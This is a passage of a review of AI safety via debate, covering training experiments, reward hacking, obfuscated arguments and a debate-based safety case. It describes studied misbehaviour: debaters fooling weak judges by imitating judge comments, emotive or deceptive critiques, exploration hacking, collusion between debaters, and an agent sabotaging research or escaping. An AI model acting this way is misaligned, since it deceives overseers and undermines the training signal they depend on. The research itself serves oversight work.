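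Selecting the most persuasive of several drafts, as Khan and colleagues did, brings debaters somewhat closer to equilibrium, but it can only pick from arguments the model already produces. A trick that appears in one draft in 10,000 has about a 0.16% chance of appearing among 16 drafts. Reinforcement learning can make the trick a little more common each time it helps win a debate, until the model uses it in nearly every debate. The closest test of the theory is to reward debaters for winning over many training steps and measure whether the debater defending the true answer still tends to win.

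### Early attempts with hidden stories

In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 on QuALITY questions about stories that the judge could not see. Two copies of the model each wrote one statement arguing for an assigned answer, without reading the other's. The winner's reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the loser's was the negative of that difference. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers to 1,586 questions, and tested both models on 500 others.

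The debaters learned to win more often. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while a judge that read no statements stayed at about 67%. But those figures combine debaters of every strength, so the gain came from training the judge. With the same judge, accuracy showed no clear trend as the debaters got stronger, but it was much lower when one debater was stronger than the other.

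A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found a small positive trend in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used a small open model, Llama 3 8B, for the debaters and the much more capable GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, so the judge's only disadvantage was that it could not see the story. They first trained the judge on human verdicts, because the original version sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time. They then had the debater write two speeches for the same side at each turn and played out the rest of the debate from each. The debater was trained to favor the speech that left the judge more confident in that side.

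The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on a test set of 433 questions. The debaters never received the correct answers during training. Consultants trained the same way also became more convincing, winning about half the time instead of 36%, but judge accuracy did not improve.

During training, debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story, while consultants cut theirs by 70% and mostly repeated themselves in their second speech. Arnesen and colleagues also tested both with a second judge, GPT-4o. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that consultants had learned tricks suited to one particular judge.

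Competition therefore seems to have encouraged better use of evidence. The comparison with double consultancy had shown that refutation added little, and verdicts were just as accurate after one turn of debate as after two. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the study can't show whether debaters would learn to choose the true side.

### A weak judge of mathematics

In an experiment published in August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues let the debater choose its answer. They trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no training. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The larger model began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

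One model plays both roles. As Alice, it writes a solution. As Bob, it reads the solution and writes a critique, and in some runs Alice then writes a rebuttal. Both may reason in private before writing. The judge votes on whether Alice's final answer is correct, and the two split the reward according to the votes. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice without Bob. In one more run, they rewarded Alice for matching the true answers, to estimate how well training could work with a perfect signal.

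They measured the judge's performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge approves, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it approves and FN the correct ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are correct. If the judge approves 70 of the correct ones and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.58. If Alice then learns to disguise her mistakes, so that the judge approves 73 correct solutions but rejects only 5 wrong ones, its accuracy falls from 85% to 78% while its MCC halves to 0.29. MCC also falls if Bob persuades the judge to reject correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues count a fall in MCC during training as reward hacking,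 the general term for raising a score without doing the task better.

| What determines Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy of Alice's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

True answers raised the peak by 4.7 percentage points over the judge alone. Debate raised it by 2.1 points, recovering 45% of the gap.

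That percentage is less certain than the ranking. It depends on a single run with true answers, and the interval for that run's peak extends down to about 75.9%. If the peak were actually that low, the same 2.1 points would be about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but concede that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

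### Keeping accuracy after the peak

Accuracy fell after its peak when Alice trained without Bob, but levelled off when Bob took part. Kenton and colleagues rightly consider this more important than the difference between the peaks. They found each peak by checking Alice's answers against an answer key. A developer who uses debate on questions that nobody can answer has no key and can't tell when to stop training, because the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. Comparing the peaks therefore makes training without a critic look better than it would be in use.

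Transcripts show that when Bob was not there to object, Alice fooled the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60% of the way through. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice did not develop this habit, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

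Rewards also proved stronger than instructions. The standard prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because he lost votes when he agreed with Alice. In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. After training, she ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. How a model argues when prompted is therefore a poor guide to how it will argue after training. The test is weaker evidence about a model with a hidden aim acquired in training, which may be harder to remove than an instruction in a prompt.

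Rebuttals helped only the weakened judge. With rebuttals, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's did without them, but fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. This is plausible, because a judge can make many mistakes and still reward correct answers more often than wrong ones, as long as the debaters have not learned to cause its mistakes.

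### Critiques of at most 150 words

These results depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques, a restriction that is not in the theorems. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew longer as he learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long arguments. He won on almost every problem, and the accuracy of Alice's answers collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques above a set length. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, which gave similar accuracy, and did not limit Bob's private reasoning. At 150 words he was already more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game.

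In their blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues attribute Bob's strength partly to the order of play. Alice has to write a solution that will survive any critique, and Bob then adapts his critique to what she wrote. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. On this view it doesn't matter if Bob lies, because developers will discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They concede that Bob fell short of this ideal. He found real mistakes, but also demanded in capital letters that the judge reject the solution.

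The theorem's third condition is that the judge is right about the step where the debate ends. Training tests this condition harder than prompted debates do, because it rewards debaters for exploiting the judge's errors. The standard judge failed to meet the condition when critiques could be any length, but did much better when they were short. So the length limit restricted the debates to ones where this judge was hard to fool, without making the judge reliable in general. The researchers found this restriction by trial and error, on problems with known answers.

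A word limit may also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle flaw. In the formal debates, the critic only has to point to one bad gate, but explaining a gap in a page of mathematics to a reader who is weak at the subject may take more than 150 words.

Another experiment suggests that the judge was also hard to convince of the truth. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's model fixed and trained Bob with the help of the answer key. He learned to assess her solutions well when they rewarded him for saying whether the solutions were correct, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They don't know whether the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too erratic for Bob to learn from. In either case, the theorems depend on the judge accepting Bob's point when he recognises a mistake, and his ability to recognise one did not ensure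 that.

### Better answers from a judge that is getting worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those that Wells and colleagues reported earlier in 2026. Wells and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose more with a critic than without one, although this comparison rests on one training run per method. But the judge became less accurate as training went on, because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

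The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms. In the longer version of the game, where the critic spoke both second and last, it learned to say at first that the solution looked correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

A proposer can learn from a judge that rejects most correct solutions, as long as the judge approves correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge approves 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. A correct solution then receives five times as much reward on average, so training favours it. The theorems are about whether the verdict is correct, and by their standard a judge that rejects 90% of correct solutions has failed. A developer who wants only a model that solves problems might accept this. But learning depends on the small gap between the two approval rates, which could vanish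 as the critic improves, and the developer would not be able to tell from the reward.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast to the difficulty of the tasks. The model in the other study could already solve most of its problems, and the judge could already tell most right answers from wrong ones, so an honest critic could add little. They think this is why Wells and others limited each response to 768 tokens (word fragments), which artificially handicapped the model. The problems Kenton and colleagues used were harder and left both roles with something to learn.

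Wells and others blamed the rules instead. Their critic always gained when the judge rejected a solution, and it always had the last word. Those rules can't be the whole explanation, because both applied to Bob in the main runs by Kenton and colleagues, where the judge did much better. The limit on critiques in those runs is a more likely reason for the difference. Without it, Bob also learned to overwhelm the judge, but accuracy kept rising, whereas it collapsed in the study by Wells and others. The two studies also used different models, judges and problems, and no experiment has changed these one at a time.

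### Does the critic need training?

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould and colleagues separated the effect of having a critic from the effect of making the critic better at winning. They imitated training by sampling. For each of 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced more than 50,000 texts per problem, at a cost of about $500. A weaker judge scored the exchanges.

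The researchers could then calculate what stronger players would have done, working backwards from the last move. A stronger critic is more likely to choose the critiques that lower a solution's score most, and a stronger proposer is more likely to choose solutions that still score well after those critiques. A player's strength is the number of texts, *n*, that it draws at random before keeping the best. With 50 texts to draw from and *n* equal to 10, the player uses its best text with probability 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% when *n* is 1.

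On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, even though the critic was an ordinary prompted model. Strengthening the critic as just described made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks. Rebuttals helped with programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs, where letting the proposer think longer helped more than debate.

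A follow-up experiment compared two uses of extra critiques, picking the most damaging one and averaging the judge's score over all of them, which makes the score less erratic. Averaging helped a great deal, but picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the apparent benefit of competition therefore came from asking a noisy judge several times.

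Better critics did help on some problems, usually by finding an input on which a program fails. One program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. In the strongest critique, the critic tested the formula on a centre point joined to two others, where it gives 6, and told the judge that the correct number was 4. The judge then gave the program practically no chance of being right. The program was wrong, but the correct number is 5, because the first move from the centre reaches one outer point and getting from there to the other takes four more moves on average. The judge reached the right verdict by accepting a false claim, an error that measuring only the judge's accuracy would miss.

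Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic, Bob, alongside Alice, because in their preliminary runs a critic that did not learn was no better than none. One reason for the disagreement may be that Gould and colleagues treated each problem separately. Their method can find the solution that best fools the judge on one problem, but unlike reinforcement learning, it can't find a trick and apply it to other problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, Alice's skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than her skill at mathematics did. A fixed critic may be enough until the proposer learns a trick that works against it across problems.

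Gould and colleagues also suspect that their problems were too easy and their selection too mild for a stronger critic to matter. To save money, they had switched off the debaters' private reasoning, so a critic would often announce a flaw, realise it was not one, and move on. By the time it found a real error, the judge had reason to distrust it. Their result is therefore better evidence that a prompted critic helps than that training a critic is pointless.

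### Has training reached an equilibrium?

The fourth condition, that the debaters play close to optimally, is hard to check from win rates, because debaters who improve equally keep winning the same share of debates, as they would if neither improved. Kenton and colleagues therefore had Alice debate versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training, and had Bob debate such versions of Alice. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and Bob after about 25%. They saw no clear sign of either debater cycling back to an old strategy.

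This is evidence that learning had stopped, which is weaker than evidence of equilibrium. An equilibrium would also have to withstand strategies that training never tried, and Bob's opponents in this test were all closely related to the Alice he had trained against. Bob may have stopped learning because no better critique existed, because the judge would not respond to one, or because one model was learning two conflicting roles at once.

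Alice's accuracy levelled off 2.6 points below the run with true answers. Her reward would have been as good as the answer key if every debate had ended in the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues cannot say whether the judge's errors or the difficulties of training two roles caused the gap.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues knew of no theory to explain why self-play should settle on optimal play. They noted that keeping a pool of past opponents can prevent cycles, as in the first version of the Go program AlphaGo, but that this is not guaranteed to work. The gap was still open in 2025, when *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Training would have to find the equilibrium in a realistic time, and that equilibrium would have to be the most likely result. The main threat to the second claim is exploration hacking,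 in which a model avoids trying behaviour that training would otherwise reinforce, and the sketch offers no good evidence that this won't happen.

Kenton and colleagues point out that two misaligned debaters could also cooperate to fool the judge, and that even in theory debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. They hope to avoid such cooperation by starting with models that do not yet collude and rewarding competition from the beginning.

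Reaching an equilibrium would not be enough if the judge had exploitable weaknesses. If a judge favours long critiques, the best strategy may be to write long critiques, whatever their merits. Bob probably played closer to optimally for his game without a word limit than with the 150-word limit, but the results were worse. More training therefore brings an experiment closer to meeting the theorem's fourth condition but makes the third harder to meet.

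Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used reinforcement learning to train debaters under prover-estimator debate, a protocol with better guarantees. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions from QuALITY. In line with the theory, they updated the estimator five times for each prover update. The estimator's probabilities did not improve steadily, and the prover's reward stayed near or below zero.

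Guan and Hou's evidence is too weak to support their inference of a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training. The prover's behaviour barely changed during training, so the experiment hardly tested where the incentives would lead. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator mostly answered with probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow to save computing power, which removed the long arguments that the protocol was designed to handle. The models were too small to play the game well enough to show whether its equilibrium can be learned.

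## What researchers make of the gap and how it could be tested

Guan and Hou's debates were too shallow to show whether prover-estimator debate can withstand obfuscation. Irving makes a similar complaint about most of the experiments since 2020. Some other researchers find the experiments encouraging, while others doubt that any such experiments could show that debate works on systems far more capable than people.

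### Rival readings of the record

Julian Michael, who worked on several of the hidden-text studies, reported "lots of nice positive evidence for debate in some settings" in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from about the end of 2024. Michael was especially encouraged that judges got better at finding the truth as debaters got better at winning, which suggests that further optimization would help. But Michael also pointed out that the good results came from one kind of task, that Google DeepMind's tests on other tasks had disappointed, and that models were poor at both judging and debating. Michael expected debate to need as much human feedback and investment as developers already put into RLHF.

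*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* separates the aim of training a model so that honesty is its best policy from the aim of catching false statements by a model already in use. Studies of judge accuracy with untrained debaters bear mainly on the second aim. Michael wanted evidence on the first, from models that become more accurate because they trained through debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues have since produced some, for competition mathematics and with short critiques. Elasky and colleagues have also found gains where the judge sees the whole problem, so the evidence is now somewhat better than Michael described.

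Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's June 2025 post, Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expected what language models learn on checkable tasks to carry over to looser questions, such as which experiment to run next, well enough to be usable. He asked how much it would cost to make that carry-over more reliable. If his expectation is right, the practical value of debate depends on the answer. None of the experiments described so far compared debate with other ways of spending the same money on this problem.

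Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects the alignment of superhuman systems to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them (gustaf, 2026). *Transcript* records his debate with Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, where Irving raised his hand high to show, as the two had agreed, that their disagreement was large.

Debate experiments can hardly settle that dispute because they need an answer key, which limits them to questions that people can answer or machines can check. The nearest evidence comes from Engels and colleagues, who extrapolated to almost no useful oversight across a gap of 400 rating points, but they used untrained debaters and few questions. In the 2025 discussion, Irving wrote that any protocol like debate needs a "B knows what A knows" invariant. Supervising a superhuman debater would therefore require a superhuman opponent that developers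 could rely on to compete.

### Why a good score may say little about obfuscation

In the same discussion, Irving told Barnes that experiments on scalable oversight since the original work had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments. Irving thought that, as a result, too little empirical work had examined the problem in detail.

Some debate studies are underpowered, meaning their samples are too small to detect an effect of a given size. The 2023 study of human debaters had 154 debates and a judge accuracy of 84%, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. If obfuscated arguments had changed the verdict in three debates out of a hundred, researchers could not have detected this from the accuracy figure.

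The main weakness is the choice of questions, which a larger sample would not fix. Suppose a dishonest debater has to claim that the alien ship in a short story works for bounty hunters. A thousand-step argument for this would be pointless, because the honest debater can quote the line in which the ship mentions its masters. The dishonest debater does better by quoting selectively. Ten thousand such debates would reduce the margin of error to less than one percentage point and measure precisely how well judges resist selective quotation, but researchers would still not know what happens when no short passage refutes the lie.

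Much the same applies to programming problems, where one failing input shows that a program is wrong. Competition mathematics leaves more room for obfuscation, and the training runs gave Alice a strong reason to look for winning tricks. But a capable critic can often solve the problem himself and see that her answer is wrong without finding the flaw in her reasoning. Alice could also use an easier trick than obfuscation, imitating the judge's comments. Irving made the complaint a year before those runs, and it applies to them less fully than to the story debates.

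Barnes also objected to the usual measure of success, which is whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Showing this takes many sessions, so each has to be cheap and shallow. For example, an experimenter needs about 260 sessions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 74% and 84%. Barnes preferred to use well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply, and to ask a stricter question, "did it get the correct answer with very high reliability".

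The stricter standard can take fewer debates to test. If judges are right in 29 debates out of 29, an experimenter can rule out a true accuracy below 90% with 95% confidence. One mistake raises the number of debates needed to 46. With so few debates, an expert could spend several hours on each. Ruling out an accuracy below 99% would take 299 debates without an error. Any of these accuracy estimates would hold only for questions and debaters like those in the test.

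### What a safety case would need

Developers may one day have to rely on debate before anyone can check its results. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, May 2025) outlines the safety case developers would then have to make, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The sketch concerns a somewhat superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results.

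The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours on work that would take a human one or two weeks, and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the data centre. The company trains the agent through debate beforehand and continues to do so during use. A separately trained version of the model also debates each finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

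Since nobody can check the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a (simulated) person to judge the end point of each line of argument. Debate is supposed to reach nearly the same answers with a tiny fraction of the work. The case depends on the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Kind of claim | Support that the sketch asks for or offers |
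|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game well | Mathematical | A proof |
| Training leads to such play | Mostly empirical | Rewards that level off, sensible outputs, better theory of training |
| Debaters do not avoid strategies that would earn more reward | Empirical | Early ideas only |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as the full procedure | Mathematical | A proof |
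| The full procedure finds the truth | Partly empirical | Theoretical arguments and a search for counterexamples |
| People make few systematic errors at the end points | Empirical | Trial debates |
| The model that stands in for those people predicts them faithfully | Empirical | Tests of the model's capacity to scheme |
| Small errors do not overturn the answer | Empirical for a given set of questions | None yet |
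| Training during use keeps errors rare | Partly empirical | Checks on the retraining process |
| Rare errors cannot add up to serious harm | Empirical | Analysis of possible attacks |

The theorems in the debate literature mostly address the two mathematical rows, so even a flawless proof would leave the other rows open. Buhl and colleagues judge that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and they expected good human judgments to be among the hardest parts to secure. They chose AI research partly because they thought people would have fewer moral and emotional biases about it than about other subjects. But in the discussion the following month, Irving warned that people "love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". If judges share that optimism, a debate about a new safety method could end on a question they tend to get wrong.

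Research also depends on taste, which may be hard to defend step by step. An ambiguous term may also change meaning between branches, and people who see only the end points may miss the change. Cross-examination can expose it, but prover-estimator debate has no equivalent.

To illustrate the last row of the table, suppose sabotage takes 20 bad actions, the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, and 0.5% of its actions are bad. The average run then has five bad actions, and if they occur independently, fewer than one run in a million would reach 20. But if the agent could concentrate its bad actions in certain runs, the 500 expected across 100 runs would be enough for 25 successful acts of sabotage. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre to prevent such coordination, but acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

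*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the more general objection that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a finished system at deployment, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce hazards. This criticism is only partly fair to the debate sketch, which includes training during use and identifies missing evidence before anyone has built the system. But the sketch is mainly an argument about whether the agent is honest, and it works through only one of its three threats, research sabotage, leaving malicious code and the agent's escape for similar arguments.

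### Building questions that invite obfuscation

Irving hoped for new datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments. Barnes sees two ways the problem might be manageable, and these suggest what the datasets should measure.

Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. Barnes thought it "definitely plausible" that the 2020 recipe for building them fails for most claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together. Experimenters could test this across many subjects by rewarding dishonest debaters for arguments whose flaws their opponents fail to locate. If the dishonest debaters kept contradicting themselves after a few steps, that would support Barnes's more hopeful view.

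Alternatively, a protocol might distinguish arguments in which debaters can tell which branch contains a flaw from those in which they can't. In the RSA-2048 example, the debaters could tell if a lemma in Bob's proof was wrong, but not which of Alice's ranges contained a factor. To measure this ability, experimenters could plant a flaw at a random place in a sound argument and ask debaters to find it by repeatedly choosing between two branches. Debaters who choose correctly 99% of the time would reach the flaw after ten choices in about 90% of attempts. That figure falls to 35% if they choose correctly 90% of the time, and to 0.1% if they guess. The accuracy of a single choice would help predict how deep a debate can safely go.

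Pfau proposed a dataset for studying stable arguments. The debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X, but the judge does not, and they debate whether the proof uses theorem Y. The dishonest debater may present a different, correct proof, so the judge can't answer the question by checking its logic. Both sides have to argue about which proof is more natural or clear, a judgment similar to those involved in research advice. Pfau found it hard to say what independent evidence would look like in such a debate. That makes the dataset a good test of how often stable arguments exist. It is a poorer test of an ability gap, because the judge could answer by reading the page, and the rules would have to forbid quoting it.

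Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge given three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. A smaller experiment could address this open question by giving judges sets of studies, some of which secretly rely on the same data, and checking whether the judges notice. If they do not, one of the main reasons to expect stable arguments to be common would be much weaker.

The scoring should count true claims that the judge rejects as well as false ones that the judge accepts, since a judge could avoid being fooled by rejecting every long argument. Most experiments force the judge to choose between two answers, so their results cannot show whether a judge was deceived or had no basis for a verdict. In 2023, Anthropic's debate researchers considered a framework in which a debate could end undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case.

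### People or models

In 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed experiments in which people stand in for the AI systems, because models could not yet discuss difficult questions realistically. The OpenAI debates followed this plan. Afterwards, Barnes and Christiano thought that the next steps, such as finding reasons to trust what models learn, probably suited machine-learning experiments or theory better than further human experiments. By 2025, Irving wanted more of both. Models can now argue at length and train over thousands of debates, but learning how people judge still requires studying people, because a model judge may have different weaknesses.

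Brown-Cohen and Irving thought the biggest empirical question for training experiments was how to design a setup that works. They thought the protocol as written might be too restrictive to train on, and suggested keeping only its main features. Guan and Hou's attempt with small models left the question open, and the sensitivity-based protocol was presented without any training runs. Buhl and colleagues also suggest freezing Alice after training and then training Bob further against her. If her reward barely fell, they would take that as evidence that she had not been avoiding better strategies.

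In 2025, Irving invited collaborators to work with AISI on these problems and pointed academics and non-profit groups to AISI's grants of up to £200,000. He has since cofounded Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a research organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence, and announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Resolution pursues several approaches, so the size of the grant is a poor guide to how much debate experiments will receive.

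### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematics could supply correct answers to questions far beyond the judge's ability, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Buhl and colleagues propose comparing human judgments with the correct answers in fields like this, though they warn that people who judge well in mathematics may not judge well in other fields.

To test debate, the researchers would keep the formal proof and the checking program to themselves. The debaters would argue in ordinary language about a theorem that the judge could not prove, and narrow their dispute to a single inference. The researchers could also alter one step of a long proof and use the checker to confirm that the proof now fails there. They would then know whether each turn of the debate moved towards the flaw or away from it, and whether the judge was right about the final inference, neither of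 which can be learned from an overall accuracy score.

Gould and colleagues have already included formal proofs among the problems in their debate experiment. The debates ended after a critique or a rebuttal, so the experiment did not test whether debaters can follow a long argument down to a single faulty step.

The newer protocols reject many sound proofs, so mathematics is better suited to testing the older recursive rules than to testing whether honest debaters can win under the newer ones. Mathematics can still test whether the newer rules stop a liar. A researcher could multiply two large secret primes and have Alice argue that the product has no factors by halving the range of possible factors ten times. Under the older rules, Bob can only guess which half contains the factor, and should reach the right interval about once in 1,024 debates. Under prover-estimator debate, he can divide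 his doubt between the halves, and Alice's average reward should be close to zero. The test would need no human answer key. If the older rules did not fail, the researcher would know the experiment was too weak to detect obfuscation.
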